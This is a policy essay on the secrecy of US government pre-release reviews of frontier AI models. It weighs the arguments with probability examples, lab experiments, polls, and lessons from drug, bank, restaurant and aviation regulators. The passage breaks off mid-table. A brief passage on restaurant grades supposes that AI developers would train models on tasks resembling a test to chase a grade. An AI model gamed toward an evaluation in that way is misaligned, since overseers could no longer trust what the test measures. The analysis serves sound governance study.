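The government has stronger grounds for withholding some records than others. In its October letter, it warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and explained that the names of trusted partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. There is a good case for protecting those names, since a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would also help anyone who wanted to steal that access.

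It is harder to see why every line of the framework needs the same protection. Officials had already presented the text to a group of companies, and the June order classified the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. The text might contain a few sensitive details about where models are stored or how officials examine them, which the government could redact. But the government maintained in its letter that it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the 60 pages.

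Governments often keep legal advice private so that officials can ask their lawyers frank questions, but the White House could publish a short statement of the law it relies on without releasing that advice. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wrote to the White House to ask for the framework, told CBS News that the public had a right to know "the government's interpretation of the law".

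Companies had mixed views. OpenAI was the clearest supporter of government testing. It called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's technical ability, according to the Hindustan Times. But analysts told the Journal that the new process could affect release plans if companies feared that national security officials would delay their models. Semafor reported a related concern that firms outside the meetings might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it. Secrecy could therefore discourage some firms from cooperating, although it was meant to protect cooperation.

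Some of the sharpest criticism came from the free-market right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy. Koopman's objection to a classification that companies cannot contest was similar. Both worried mainly about government power over private companies.

Protect Democracy objected for nearly the opposite reason. In its statement on the lawsuit, the group supported rigorous testing of frontier models but argued that this administration had used regulation to favour some companies and had retaliated against others. It said Americans should not give officials "blind trust". A headline in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* mentioned possible manipulation and corruption. The complaint makes the more limited argument that the public cannot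 check whether favouritism influenced decisions about access, and it contains no evidence that anyone corrupted a review.

Publishing the reviews would address these critics' concerns to different degrees. Protect Democracy could compare an actual decision with the written rules. Thierer might find the process less arbitrary, but would presumably still object if companies needed the government's approval to release their products.

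### Separating secrecy from the politics

Even if Protect Democracy won everything in the four categories of its narrowed lawsuit, the public would not learn how Astra or any other model did in its review. The group did not ask for test results, and it expressly said it was not seeking classified benchmarks or thresholds. The lawsuit is therefore much better evidence of distrust in secret rules and unexplained powers than of distrust in confidential test results.

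CAISI's 2024 agreements also lacked a commitment to publish results, so confidentiality alone cannot explain what changed in 2026. By August, the government had also suspended two leading models, refused to publish its rules, and reportedly told its main testing unit to stop issuing assessments. These actions overlapped too much for anyone to isolate the effect of any one of them.

The dispute with Anthropic makes it even harder to tell how secrecy affected trust. Someone who thought the administration was punishing the company might have distrusted even a fully published review, while a supporter of the administration might have accepted a secret one. The critics quoted here are lawyers, lobbyists and policy specialists, so their objections do not show what most Americans thought. CBS polling found that nearly two-thirds of respondents doubted government policy would ensure appropriate uses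 of AI, but that finding is about policy in general, not these reviews.

The case also does not show that secrecy made companies more willing to cooperate. An outsider would need to know how many companies officials approached, how many submitted a model and why the others declined. OpenAI's account of Astra identifies one participant. The government could release the totals without naming any company, which would help test its best argument for confidentiality.

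It could also publish the seven-page framework, with redactions if necessary, while keeping Astra's detailed test results secret. Protect Democracy and the Center for Democracy and Technology would then have the rules they asked for. If they still distrusted the reviews, their remaining objections would be better evidence of how withholding the outcomes affects trust.

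## What the public can infer from an unpublished result

A review whose outcome is kept secret could still reassure people if they were sure that officials would stop a dangerous model from going on sale, because they would then have little need to see the report. But most people know very little about the reviewers or their rules, and feeling reassured does not mean they have good reason to be.

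### Trust and trustworthiness

People trust someone when they willingly depend on that person to do something important, whether or not they can check up on it, according to a common definition used in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, a study of Dutch regulators by Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues. Parents, for example, depend on school inspectors because they can't inspect a school thoroughly themselves. The study measures how far people consider a regulator competent, honest and concerned for the public.

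A reviewer's actual trustworthiness depends on how many dangerous models it catches, how often it raises false alarms, and what it does about its findings. Suppose one agency spends eight weeks trying to make the model Heron misbehave, while another spends an afternoon reading slides from its developer, Larkfield. If each announces only that it has reviewed Heron, the public cannot tell which review was more thorough, and people may well prefer the agency whose director belongs to the party they support.

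More trust is not always better, because people who trust a weak review may let a dangerous model run a hospital's computers. They may also ignore a valid warning if they distrust a sound review. In the opinion piece republished by Homeland Security News Wire, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that an evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. A simple calculation shows how much of that second opinion the public still gets if officials don't publish the result.

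### What a release reveals about a secret review

Suppose officials review 100 models, ten of which have a serious flaw. The review flags eight of those ten, and it also flags nine of the 90 sound models by mistake. The other 83 models pass, including two with a flaw. (These numbers are invented, and real officials would not know how many flaws they had missed.)

Before the review, an outsider should put the chance that Heron has a serious flaw at 10 percent. If officials publish a pass, the chance falls to 2 in 83, or 2.4 percent. If they publish a flag, it rises to 8 in 17, or 47 percent. More than half of flagged models are sound, so a company can reasonably worry about officials publishing a flag without explanation.

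Now suppose officials announce only that they reviewed Heron. If Larkfield can release it regardless of what they concluded, all 100 models may go on sale and the chance stays at 10 percent. Outsiders learn nothing about Heron from the announcement, even if the review was excellent.

If officials hold back every flagged model, only the 83 that passed can go on sale. An outsider who knows this learns as much from Heron's release as from a published pass.

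There are many possibilities in between. If r is the share of flagged models that go on sale anyway, the chance that a released model has a serious flaw is

(2 + 8r) ÷ (83 + 17r)

This assumes that officials let flagged models through without knowing which ones are sound. The fractions in the table are averages over many batches of 100.

| Flagged models that go on sale | Total on sale | Number with a serious flaw | Chance for any one model |
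|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Three-quarters | 95.75 | 8 | 8.4% |
| Half | 91.5 | 6 | 6.6% |
| One in ten | 84.7 | 2.8 | 3.3% |
| None | 83 | 2 | 2.4% |

An outsider can also use r to express doubt. Someone who thinks officials are equally likely to hold back all flagged models or none should arrive at 6.6 percent, the same as if half the flagged models went on sale. Two people may reach different conclusions from the same release. Someone who strongly trusts officials might set r at one in ten and get 3.3 percent, while someone who suspects them of favouring certain companies might choose three-quarters and get 8.4 percent.

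A confidential result can reassure people only if they know the rule that links it to a model's release and believe that the rule is followed. The American order of June 2026 contains no such rule, so the release of Astra after its review gave outsiders little new evidence about the model. A rule in a statute would be easier to believe than an official's promise, especially if a court could enforce it.

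Companies may also repair a flagged model instead of abandoning it. Suppose they fixed six of the eight flawed models that the review caught and then released all 100. Four would still have a serious flaw, so the chance that any given released model had one would be 4 percent. An outsider could take comfort from knowing that companies had to make repairs and roughly how well the repairs worked, but not from knowing only about the review.

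Even when a review's outcome is published, outsiders have to trust the review. If 10 of 100 models were flawed and a careless review flagged one model in ten at random, 90 would pass on average, and nine of those would be flawed. A pass would therefore leave the chance that a model is flawed unchanged at 10 percent. To learn anything from a pass, outsiders need some evidence that the review can tell good models from bad ones.

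### Why silence can be bad news

In these examples the company had no say in what the public heard. If a company can announce its own result, its silence is evidence too. An article on the economics website VoxEU cites the two papers best known for this argument, published in 1981 by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. They wrote about sellers who know more than their customers about the quality of what they sell.

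Suppose five developers receive safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own score and can either publish it truthfully or say nothing. If nobody publishes, customers will assume that each developer has the average score of 3, so the developer with a 5 gains by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers average only 2.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes as well. That lowers the average for the rest to 2, and the developer with a 3 has a reason to publish. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes, and customers can work out that the remaining developer scored 1.

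Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process in which companies with good results volunteer them and customers infer that companies that stay silent have worse ones. If this worked reliably, a government would hardly need to require publication.

If a model can only pass or be flagged, the public can infer an unpublished result in one step. Suppose all 100 reviewed models are on sale and every company that passed says so. The 17 silent companies must have the flagged models, so each of their models has a 47 percent chance of a serious flaw.

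This reasoning depends on outsiders knowing that the company has a result to disclose, and on the company being free to disclose it with little downside. Suppose half the companies that passed say nothing because their lawyers advise against discussing any dealings with the government. On average, the silent group contains 58.5 models, nine of them flawed, so each has about a 15 percent chance of being flawed. That is still above 10 percent, but by much less than if every company that passed had disclosed its result.

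The company's statement also has to be true and specific, and Altman's "productive" was too vague. Outsiders must understand the scoring and realise that a company with a good result would normally want to share it. The American reviews don't meet these conditions very well, because companies can keep quiet about taking part and may never learn their scores.

If an agency never publishes outcomes, its silence about Heron is not evidence about Heron, because it would have said nothing whether Heron passed or failed. But people have good reason to wonder about the silence if the agency normally publishes passes.

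People may still think less of the agency if it has a policy of total secrecy. Londoño argues that such a policy invites suspicion of cronyism when officials clear a model and raises similar questions when they block one. But these suspicions are about the officials, and someone could share them and still have no idea whether Heron is safe.

### Whether people read silence that way

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If both sides had followed Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, nearly every sender would have revealed the number.

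Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender said nothing. They guessed too high, so senders with low numbers could gain by keeping quiet.

Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. An experimenter can give feedback by revealing the number after each round, but the public will seldom get similar feedback on a secret AI review. People learn about a missed flaw only if it causes visible harm and someone traces the harm to the model.

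Even with good feedback, outsiders would learn only slowly whether officials hold back flagged models. Suppose every serious flaw came to light within a year of release. The chance that the first 20 models on sale were all sound would be 61 percent if officials held back every flagged model, and 12 percent if they held back none. A clean record for 20 models would therefore raise an outsider's odds that officials hold back every flagged model, rather than none, about fivefold. In reality some flaws stay hidden, so a clean record would be weaker evidence than this.

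The laboratory game was also much simpler than AI politics. The players knew that a number existed and what the sender stood to gain. A person choosing a chatbot may not know that the government reviewed it, and so may not notice that the result is unpublished. A committed critic of the administration might infer more from the missing result than the evidence supports.

The VoxEU article advises policymakers to help customers understand what a company's silence means. For AI, a regulator could list the models it has reviewed and mark those whose developers chose not to disclose the outcome. That would satisfy one condition of the unravelling argument, but it would help only if the developers were free to disclose.

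### Experiments on openness and trust in government

We found no study that tests how people respond to unpublished AI reviews. The closest evidence, from experiments on other parts of government, only modestly supports the idea that openness builds trust.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues gave each of 1,546 Dutch adults a short description of a regulator of financial markets, education or health care. A control group read nothing more. Everyone else also read that the regulator had given an organisation a second chance after it broke the rules, then imposed a sanction a year later. Some of them read only these decisions, and others also read how the regulator had made the final one, why, or both. All participants then answered nine questions about their trust in the regulator.

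On average, people who read about the decision trusted the regulator more than the control group did, but what people had read accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in trust. Trust rose for the education and health inspectorates, but the effect for the financial regulator could not be distinguished from zero. Explaining the reasons for the decision raised trust more than other kinds of information only for the education inspectorate, whose decision participants also thought was the hardest.

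Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues had expected concrete information to make a regulator seem less distant, so that people would judge it on its work instead of on stereotypes about government. They suggest this may be harder in a field as abstract and technical as finance. Only 28 percent of participants said they had at least a reasonably good idea of what the financial regulator does, compared with more than half for each of the other two regulators. If this explanation is right, an AI testing agency would probably have the same difficulty.

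The design leaves some doubt about how far the results apply to secret reviews. The control group did not know that a decision was being withheld, so the experiment compared some information with none and did not test reactions to secrecy. All the cases also ended with a sanction, which participants generally preferred to a second chance, so people may have gained trust because the regulator was tough rather than because it was open. Three of the six researchers worked for the regulators in the study, which probably made the cases more realistic but also gave them some interest in the result.

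Other experiments have found no gain from openness, or even a loss. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues cite work by Jenny de Fine Licht in which openness made decisions seem less legitimate, especially on controversial subjects. In another of her experiments, on new rules at a school, people accepted the rules more readily when they read the reasons for them, but not when they read about the deliberations. This might be a reason for an AI agency to publish a clear explanation before it publishes its meeting minutes.

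Knowing that they could inspect an agency's work may not make people trust it much more. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, ran two experiments on "latent transparency", people's awareness that government is open to scrutiny even if they never read a document. They expected this awareness to raise trust in government agencies, but the results went against that expectation. An agency could not assume that publishing its AI reviews would be enough to make the public trust it more.

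Openness can also affect whether people object to a decision. *Linking Decision-Making Procedures to Decision Acceptance and Citizen Voice* (Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2018) reports two experiments in which people were least inclined to voice opposition when a procedure was both fair and open. When the procedure was unfair, more openness did not make them more likely to object. Officials therefore should not take a lack of complaints about a published review as proof that it was fair.

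A published review might instead increase trust in the companies. *Regulators as guardians of trust* describes an experiment in which 5,303 people saw disclosures by regulators about the businesses they supervise, framed in 12 ways. Trust in the regulated sector rose modestly, and only in some circumstances. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers that fear publication, though less so for a developer whose own model failed.

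Publishing reviews can still be worthwhile even if it does not increase public trust, because its main benefit may be that outsiders can catch errors. If an agency publishes evidence of its own poor work, the public should trust it less.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Recent polls show broad support for testing AI models before release, but their questions differed a good deal. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and gave them arguments for and against most of the proposals. Morning Consult's May survey for ARI, another advocacy group, covered 750 voters, all Republicans (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Its question about testing described it as a plan President Trump was considering and gave no counterargument. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about publishing test results, also without a counterargument.

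| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI | "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" | Support 59%, oppose 23%, not sure 18% |
| AIPI | Voluntary or required government review before release | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| ARI | Support or oppose federal testing for national security risks before release | Support 77%, oppose 13%, not sure 11% |
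| Verasight | Support or oppose making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
| Verasight | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |

The most relevant figure here is the 89 percent who supported publishing companies' test results. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows almost no difference by party, with 90 percent of Democrats and 88 percent of Republicans in favor. The figure probably overstates how firmly people hold the view, because respondents were told nothing about hackers or trade secrets and the reported answers include no "not sure". The question also was not about the government's own reviews.

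Naming a politician can also change poll responses. Verasight asked half its sample about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and the other half about the same proposal attributed to an unnamed senator. Republican support was 48 percent with the name and 59 percent without it. ARI's mention of Trump may have had the opposite effect, raising support among its Republican respondents.

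Support for testing does not mean that people want officials to do it alone. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72 percent of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for each company. Companies' own assurances seem unlikely to make up for a lack of independent testing. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

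Confidence in the government is also low. In February 2026, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in it "to regulate use of AI effectively", according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). CBS News (2026) got a similar result in its May poll.

People had mixed views of the NSA, which decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), 29 percent of adult citizens rated it trustworthy and 29 percent untrustworthy, with the rest in the middle or unsure. YouGov ran the survey in February, before the agency had that role, so the answers reflect its general reputation.

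These attitudes depend heavily on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, according to Pew Research Center, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. AP-NORC (2026) found that only 44 percent of adults had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies, and that this trust had also shifted sharply along party lines since before the 2024 election. If people judge a secret review mainly by their opinion of the president, many will change their minds after an election even if the same testers run the same tests.

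Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that a large majority of AI users support slowing AI development and say this would help build trust in the models. These predictions are useful, but people often misjudge what would change their minds, and slowing development is different from publishing a review.

An experiment could test this. Researchers could tell one group that officials had reviewed Heron and kept the outcome secret, tell a second group the same thing and add that officials hold back every flagged model, and tell a third that Heron had passed. A fourth group would hear nothing about a review. If everyone also received the figures from the 100-model example, the researchers could compare each group's estimate of the danger with the correct one. This would show which groups trusted the review more and which trusted it too much. The researchers could then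 tell participants that Heron had failed after release, and check whether people forgave a reviewer more readily if it had published its reasons beforehand. *Damage control* (Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025) used a related design with 1,568 Danes to compare five ways a regulator might communicate after a failure.

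## What other regulators learned about publishing their findings

Nobody has yet tested how secrecy affects trust in AI reviews, but regulators of drugs, banks, restaurants and aircraft have decided for decades how much of their findings to publish. Some changed their policies, which let researchers compare the results before and after. These regulators' reasons for secrecy differ a good deal, so a lesson from one industry may not apply to a model like Heron.

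### Drug rejection letters

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If the agency decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists the problems and often suggests how to fix them. For many years the FDA kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug. Its regulations generally barred it from revealing even that an application existed, because disclosure could show competitors what a company was developing.

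Companies could describe the letters in their own words. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA published a study in the BMJ, a medical journal, that checked how candid those descriptions were. They divided 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into separate statements about each drug's problems and looked for the same points in the companies' press releases. The releases matched 93 of the 687 statements, or 14 percent, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The share was about the same for statements on safety and on whether the drug worked.

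The Rheumatologist reports that companies issued no press release for 11 of 61 FDA letters, and that for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons from company announcements in 24 of the 61 cases.

The 14 percent figure probably makes companies look somewhat worse than they were, because it gives a minor manufacturing query the same weight as a patient's death. But companies also left out serious matters. Thirty-two letters asked for a new clinical trial, and only 59 percent of the matching press releases mentioned the request, according to Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections*. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned this.

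Companies disclosed even less when fewer people were watching. The FDA sometimes finds an application so deficient that it refuses to begin a full review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had announced only 16 of 103 such refusals, and 5 percent of the reasons. Investors often know roughly when the FDA will rule on a drug, so they notice if the date passes without an announcement, but few are watching for a refusal to begin the review. This fits the argument that silence counts against a company only if outsiders know there is something to disclose.

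An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010. Industry objected that they contained confidential business information, and the agency did nothing. Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner who also decided against publication, said afterwards that the obstacle was the staff needed to redact the letters, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 complete response letters in the name of "radical transparency", but Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025) points out that all of them concerned drugs the agency had since approved and nearly all were already public. The FDA made a bigger change that September, when it posted 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly.

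The agency has struggled to keep that promise. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company, asking that manufacturers get advance notice of each release and ten days to contest it (BioSpace, *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*). The petition cited published letters in which the FDA had failed to redact confidential material. Another company, Capricor, complained that it had received no warning and that the FDA had misread its data (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA stopped releasing letters that month, then posted 14 more on 10 July, days after confirming the pause (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*, 2026). By November the releases appeared to have stopped again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter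 disclosures*, 2026).

The law is also unsettled. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argued that existing regulations prohibit the FDA from disclosing an application this early. According to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, the agency has planned a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. It has also asked Congress for explicit authority.

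Analysts told BioSpace that companies have become more forthcoming about rejections since July 2025 (*FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). That is plausible, since a company gains little from a slanted account that the FDA may soon contradict, but it is only the analysts' impression. Repeating Lurie's count on letters from before and after the change could test this.

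The drug evidence is a strong reason not to rely on AI developers to summarise their own reviews. If Larkfield described a review of Heron the way these companies described their letters, the public would miss most of what officials found. The evidence also shows that regulators who promise to publish need a budget, a redaction procedure and a legal basis. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports that Europe's drug regulator usually publishes an assessment when it refuses a drug, and that it requires companies to justify each redaction they propose but makes the final decision itself.

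A drug that gets a rejection letter stays off the market, so patients have some protection even if the letter is secret. Secrecy does the most harm to investors, volunteers in the drug's trials and scientists who might repeat the same mistake. No comparable rule keeps an AI model off the American market after a bad review, so secrecy could leave its users exposed as well.

### Bank ratings and stress tests

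American bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. They also warn the bank about particular faults. Neither the examiners nor the bank may normally publish the ratings or the warnings.

The usual justification for keeping bank examinations confidential is the fear of a run. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. Its loans are worth $110 million if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only $80 million if it has to sell them this week. The bank can pay everyone if most depositors leave their money in, but if they all withdraw at once, it runs out of money still owing $20 million. Each depositor therefore has good reason to withdraw early if others seem about to. A published warning, even a mistaken one, could destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Confidentiality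 also makes it easier for bankers to speak frankly to examiners.

In 2009 the government did nearly the opposite. Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, explains that investors did not know what banks' assets were worth, which banks held the bad ones, or how officials would treat a bank short of capital. In February the Treasury announced a "stress test" of the 19 largest bank holding companies to estimate whether each could survive a worse-than-expected recession and keep lending. On 7 May regulators published each bank's results, which showed that ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

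Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied how share prices responded. In this kind of event study, researchers calculate how far a share moved beyond what the wider market would predict:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return over the period, M is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose a bank's α is zero and its β is 1.5. If the market rises 2 percent, the bank's shares should rise 3 percent. If they fall 1 percent instead, the abnormal return is −4 percent, and the researchers look for news that could explain it.

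They found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The more a bank's shortfall exceeded what investors probably expected, the worse its abnormal returns were. Publication therefore gave the market some new information, including bad news about named banks. Morgan wrote on the blog that this may have helped to calm the panic.

The study's finding is tentative. The sample was only 19 banks, and all three researchers published the study through the New York Fed, part of the system that ran the test. The Treasury had also promised capital to banks that could not raise it privately, which could have calmed investors by itself. Later research found that the 2009 results had no effect on share prices, and studies of subsequent tests have reached mixed conclusions. At the least, regulators published serious shortfalls during a crisis without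 setting off the run that supporters of secrecy predict.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows what can go wrong when supervisors keep their warnings confidential. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve (2023) found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it correct those they identified. The bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed released a large set of confidential records with its review, according to Shearman & Sterling's *The Regulatory Post-Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, but only seven weeks after the failure, when it was too late for depositors to use them.

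Publishing the warnings might have saved the bank by shaming its managers into acting, but it might also have started the run a year earlier. The bank's accounts for 2022 already showed investors about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to keep, against roughly $16 billion of capital, yet few depositors reacted for weeks.

It is safer to conclude that a confidential warning works only if officials enforce it, because nobody else knows about it. The Federal Reserve conceded in its review that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". If officials privately told Larkfield to fix 31 faults in Heron and Larkfield fixed only four, customers and legislators would not know to complain.

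The argument about bank runs is much weaker for AI, because a bank becomes weaker with every withdrawal, while Heron does not become more dangerous when customers abandon it. A bad review could cost Larkfield money and even threaten its survival, but that is true of most products with serious faults. The stress tests also suggest that announcing the remedy at the same time as the problem can limit alarm.

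### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants post their results in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. According to Choices, an economics magazine, before the rule only a quarter of restaurants had been clean enough for an A, and inspectors could not punish violations at restaurants scoring above 60.

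Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. The average score rose from about 75 to 90, but they attributed only about a 5 percent increase to the cards. Customers seemed to use the grades. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B.

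Some cities in the county were slower to make posting compulsory, so restaurants there received the same cards but could choose whether to display them. Their hygiene improved almost as much. A standard card may therefore be enough to make good restaurants volunteer their results. Jin and Leslie caution that hygiene may instead have improved because owners expected posting to become compulsory soon, as it did in most places.

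The finding that made the study famous was a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. In 1998 these admissions fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie used the rest of the state as a guide to what would have happened without the grades. They also looked at digestive disorders that have nothing to do with food hygiene, such as ulcers, in case something else about hospital admissions had changed. In outline, the calculation was:

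effect = (change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) for food-borne illness − the same difference for other digestive disorders

This comparison works only if Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as the rest of California without grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader showed that it probably would not have (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019). They had planned to use hospital admissions to judge a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but admissions varied too much to detect even a 20 percent effect. To understand why Los Angeles had looked so different, they collected hospital data back to 1983 and laboratory reports of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, back to 1964.

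The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the period that Jin and Leslie studied. The main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and infections fell across the region. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants at all:

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
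|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then repeated the original calculation as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. Although those counties had made no such change, the model estimated that grades had reduced food-borne admissions there by about 24 percent, compared with 27 percent in their version of the Los Angeles result. When they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and also corrected the model's treatment of other digestive disorders, the effect of the grades disappeared.

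In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original comparison with the rest of California but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California alone. Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument about illness. The neighbouring counties could have benefited from the Los Angeles grades, for example if restaurant chains cleaned up all their branches, but that would not explain why infections began to fall before 1998.

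They did not challenge the results on scores and revenue, but their criticism makes the higher scores harder to interpret. Kitchens might have become cleaner, or inspectors might have marked more generously once a B could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens had become cleaner. According to the Transparency Policy Project, other research by Ho found that grades drifted upwards in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently. It is therefore reasonable to suspect generous marking.

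Nearly 30 places around the world introduced restaurant grades after the illness finding was published and before anyone checked it. Officials or commentators cited the finding in 61 percent of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified. There is fairly good evidence that customers respond to a simple published grade, but only weak evidence on whether anyone became safer, so advocates of publishing AI reviews should be careful about promising fewer accidents.

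An AI regulator that published grades would probably see some of the same side effects. If Heron scored 89 and an A required 90, Larkfield would push hard for one more point, and an evaluator who hoped to work with Larkfield again might award it. Leslie warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that health insurers might chase the best grade even if it used the wrong criteria. AI developers could chase a grade more easily than restaurants can because they can train a model on tasks that resemble the test.

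Ho, in *Fudging the nudge*, recommends giving outsiders the detailed inspection data so they can check whether the grades are meaningful. A county can safely release data such as restaurant refrigerator temperatures because it has little potential for misuse. An AI regulator would have to withhold some of its tests, so outsiders would be less able to catch careless or generous grading.

### Confidential reports in aviation

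On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning on to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting confidential reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could ground them. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so it took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA. Its analysts remove identifying details, alert the authorities to urgent hazards, and put many of the edited reports in a public database.

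The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation another way, it will generally waive the penalty for an inadvertent mistake, provided the person filed within ten days and has no recent violations. NASA has received more than two million reports under these terms. This is good evidence that people will describe their own errors if they have reason to feel safe, though it does not show how many accidents the reports prevented.

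The reports also can't show how common a problem is. If reports of near-collisions at an airport rise from 50 to 100 in a year, near-collisions may have doubled, or a pilots' union may have reminded its members to report them.

The FAA certifies each aircraft design, airline and pilot separately from these reports, using its own inspections and tests. A pilot who honestly reports a mistake still has to pass flight tests, and an airline that has filed hundreds of frank reports still needs an operating certificate.

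The FAA's secrecy about its own view of an aircraft was much harder to defend. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected its flight-control software. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The public learned of the estimate nine months later, at a congressional hearing. Publishing it earlier might not have prevented the second crash, but airlines, pilots and foreign regulators could have asked whether instructions to pilots were enough.

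An AI version of the NASA system could be very useful. A Larkfield engineer who accidentally gave Heron too much access to the company's computers might report the mistake if someone outside Larkfield would remove the names and warn other developers. The report would be one piece of evidence about Heron, and it would not justify keeping officials' conclusion secret, since officials can test the model whether or not the engineer comes forward.

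### Sorting the cases by the purpose of secrecy

These regulators kept information secret for different purposes, and each purpose protects a different part of the record:

| Purpose of secrecy | Clearest example | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| To obtain honest reports | Aviation incident reports | The identity of the person who reports |
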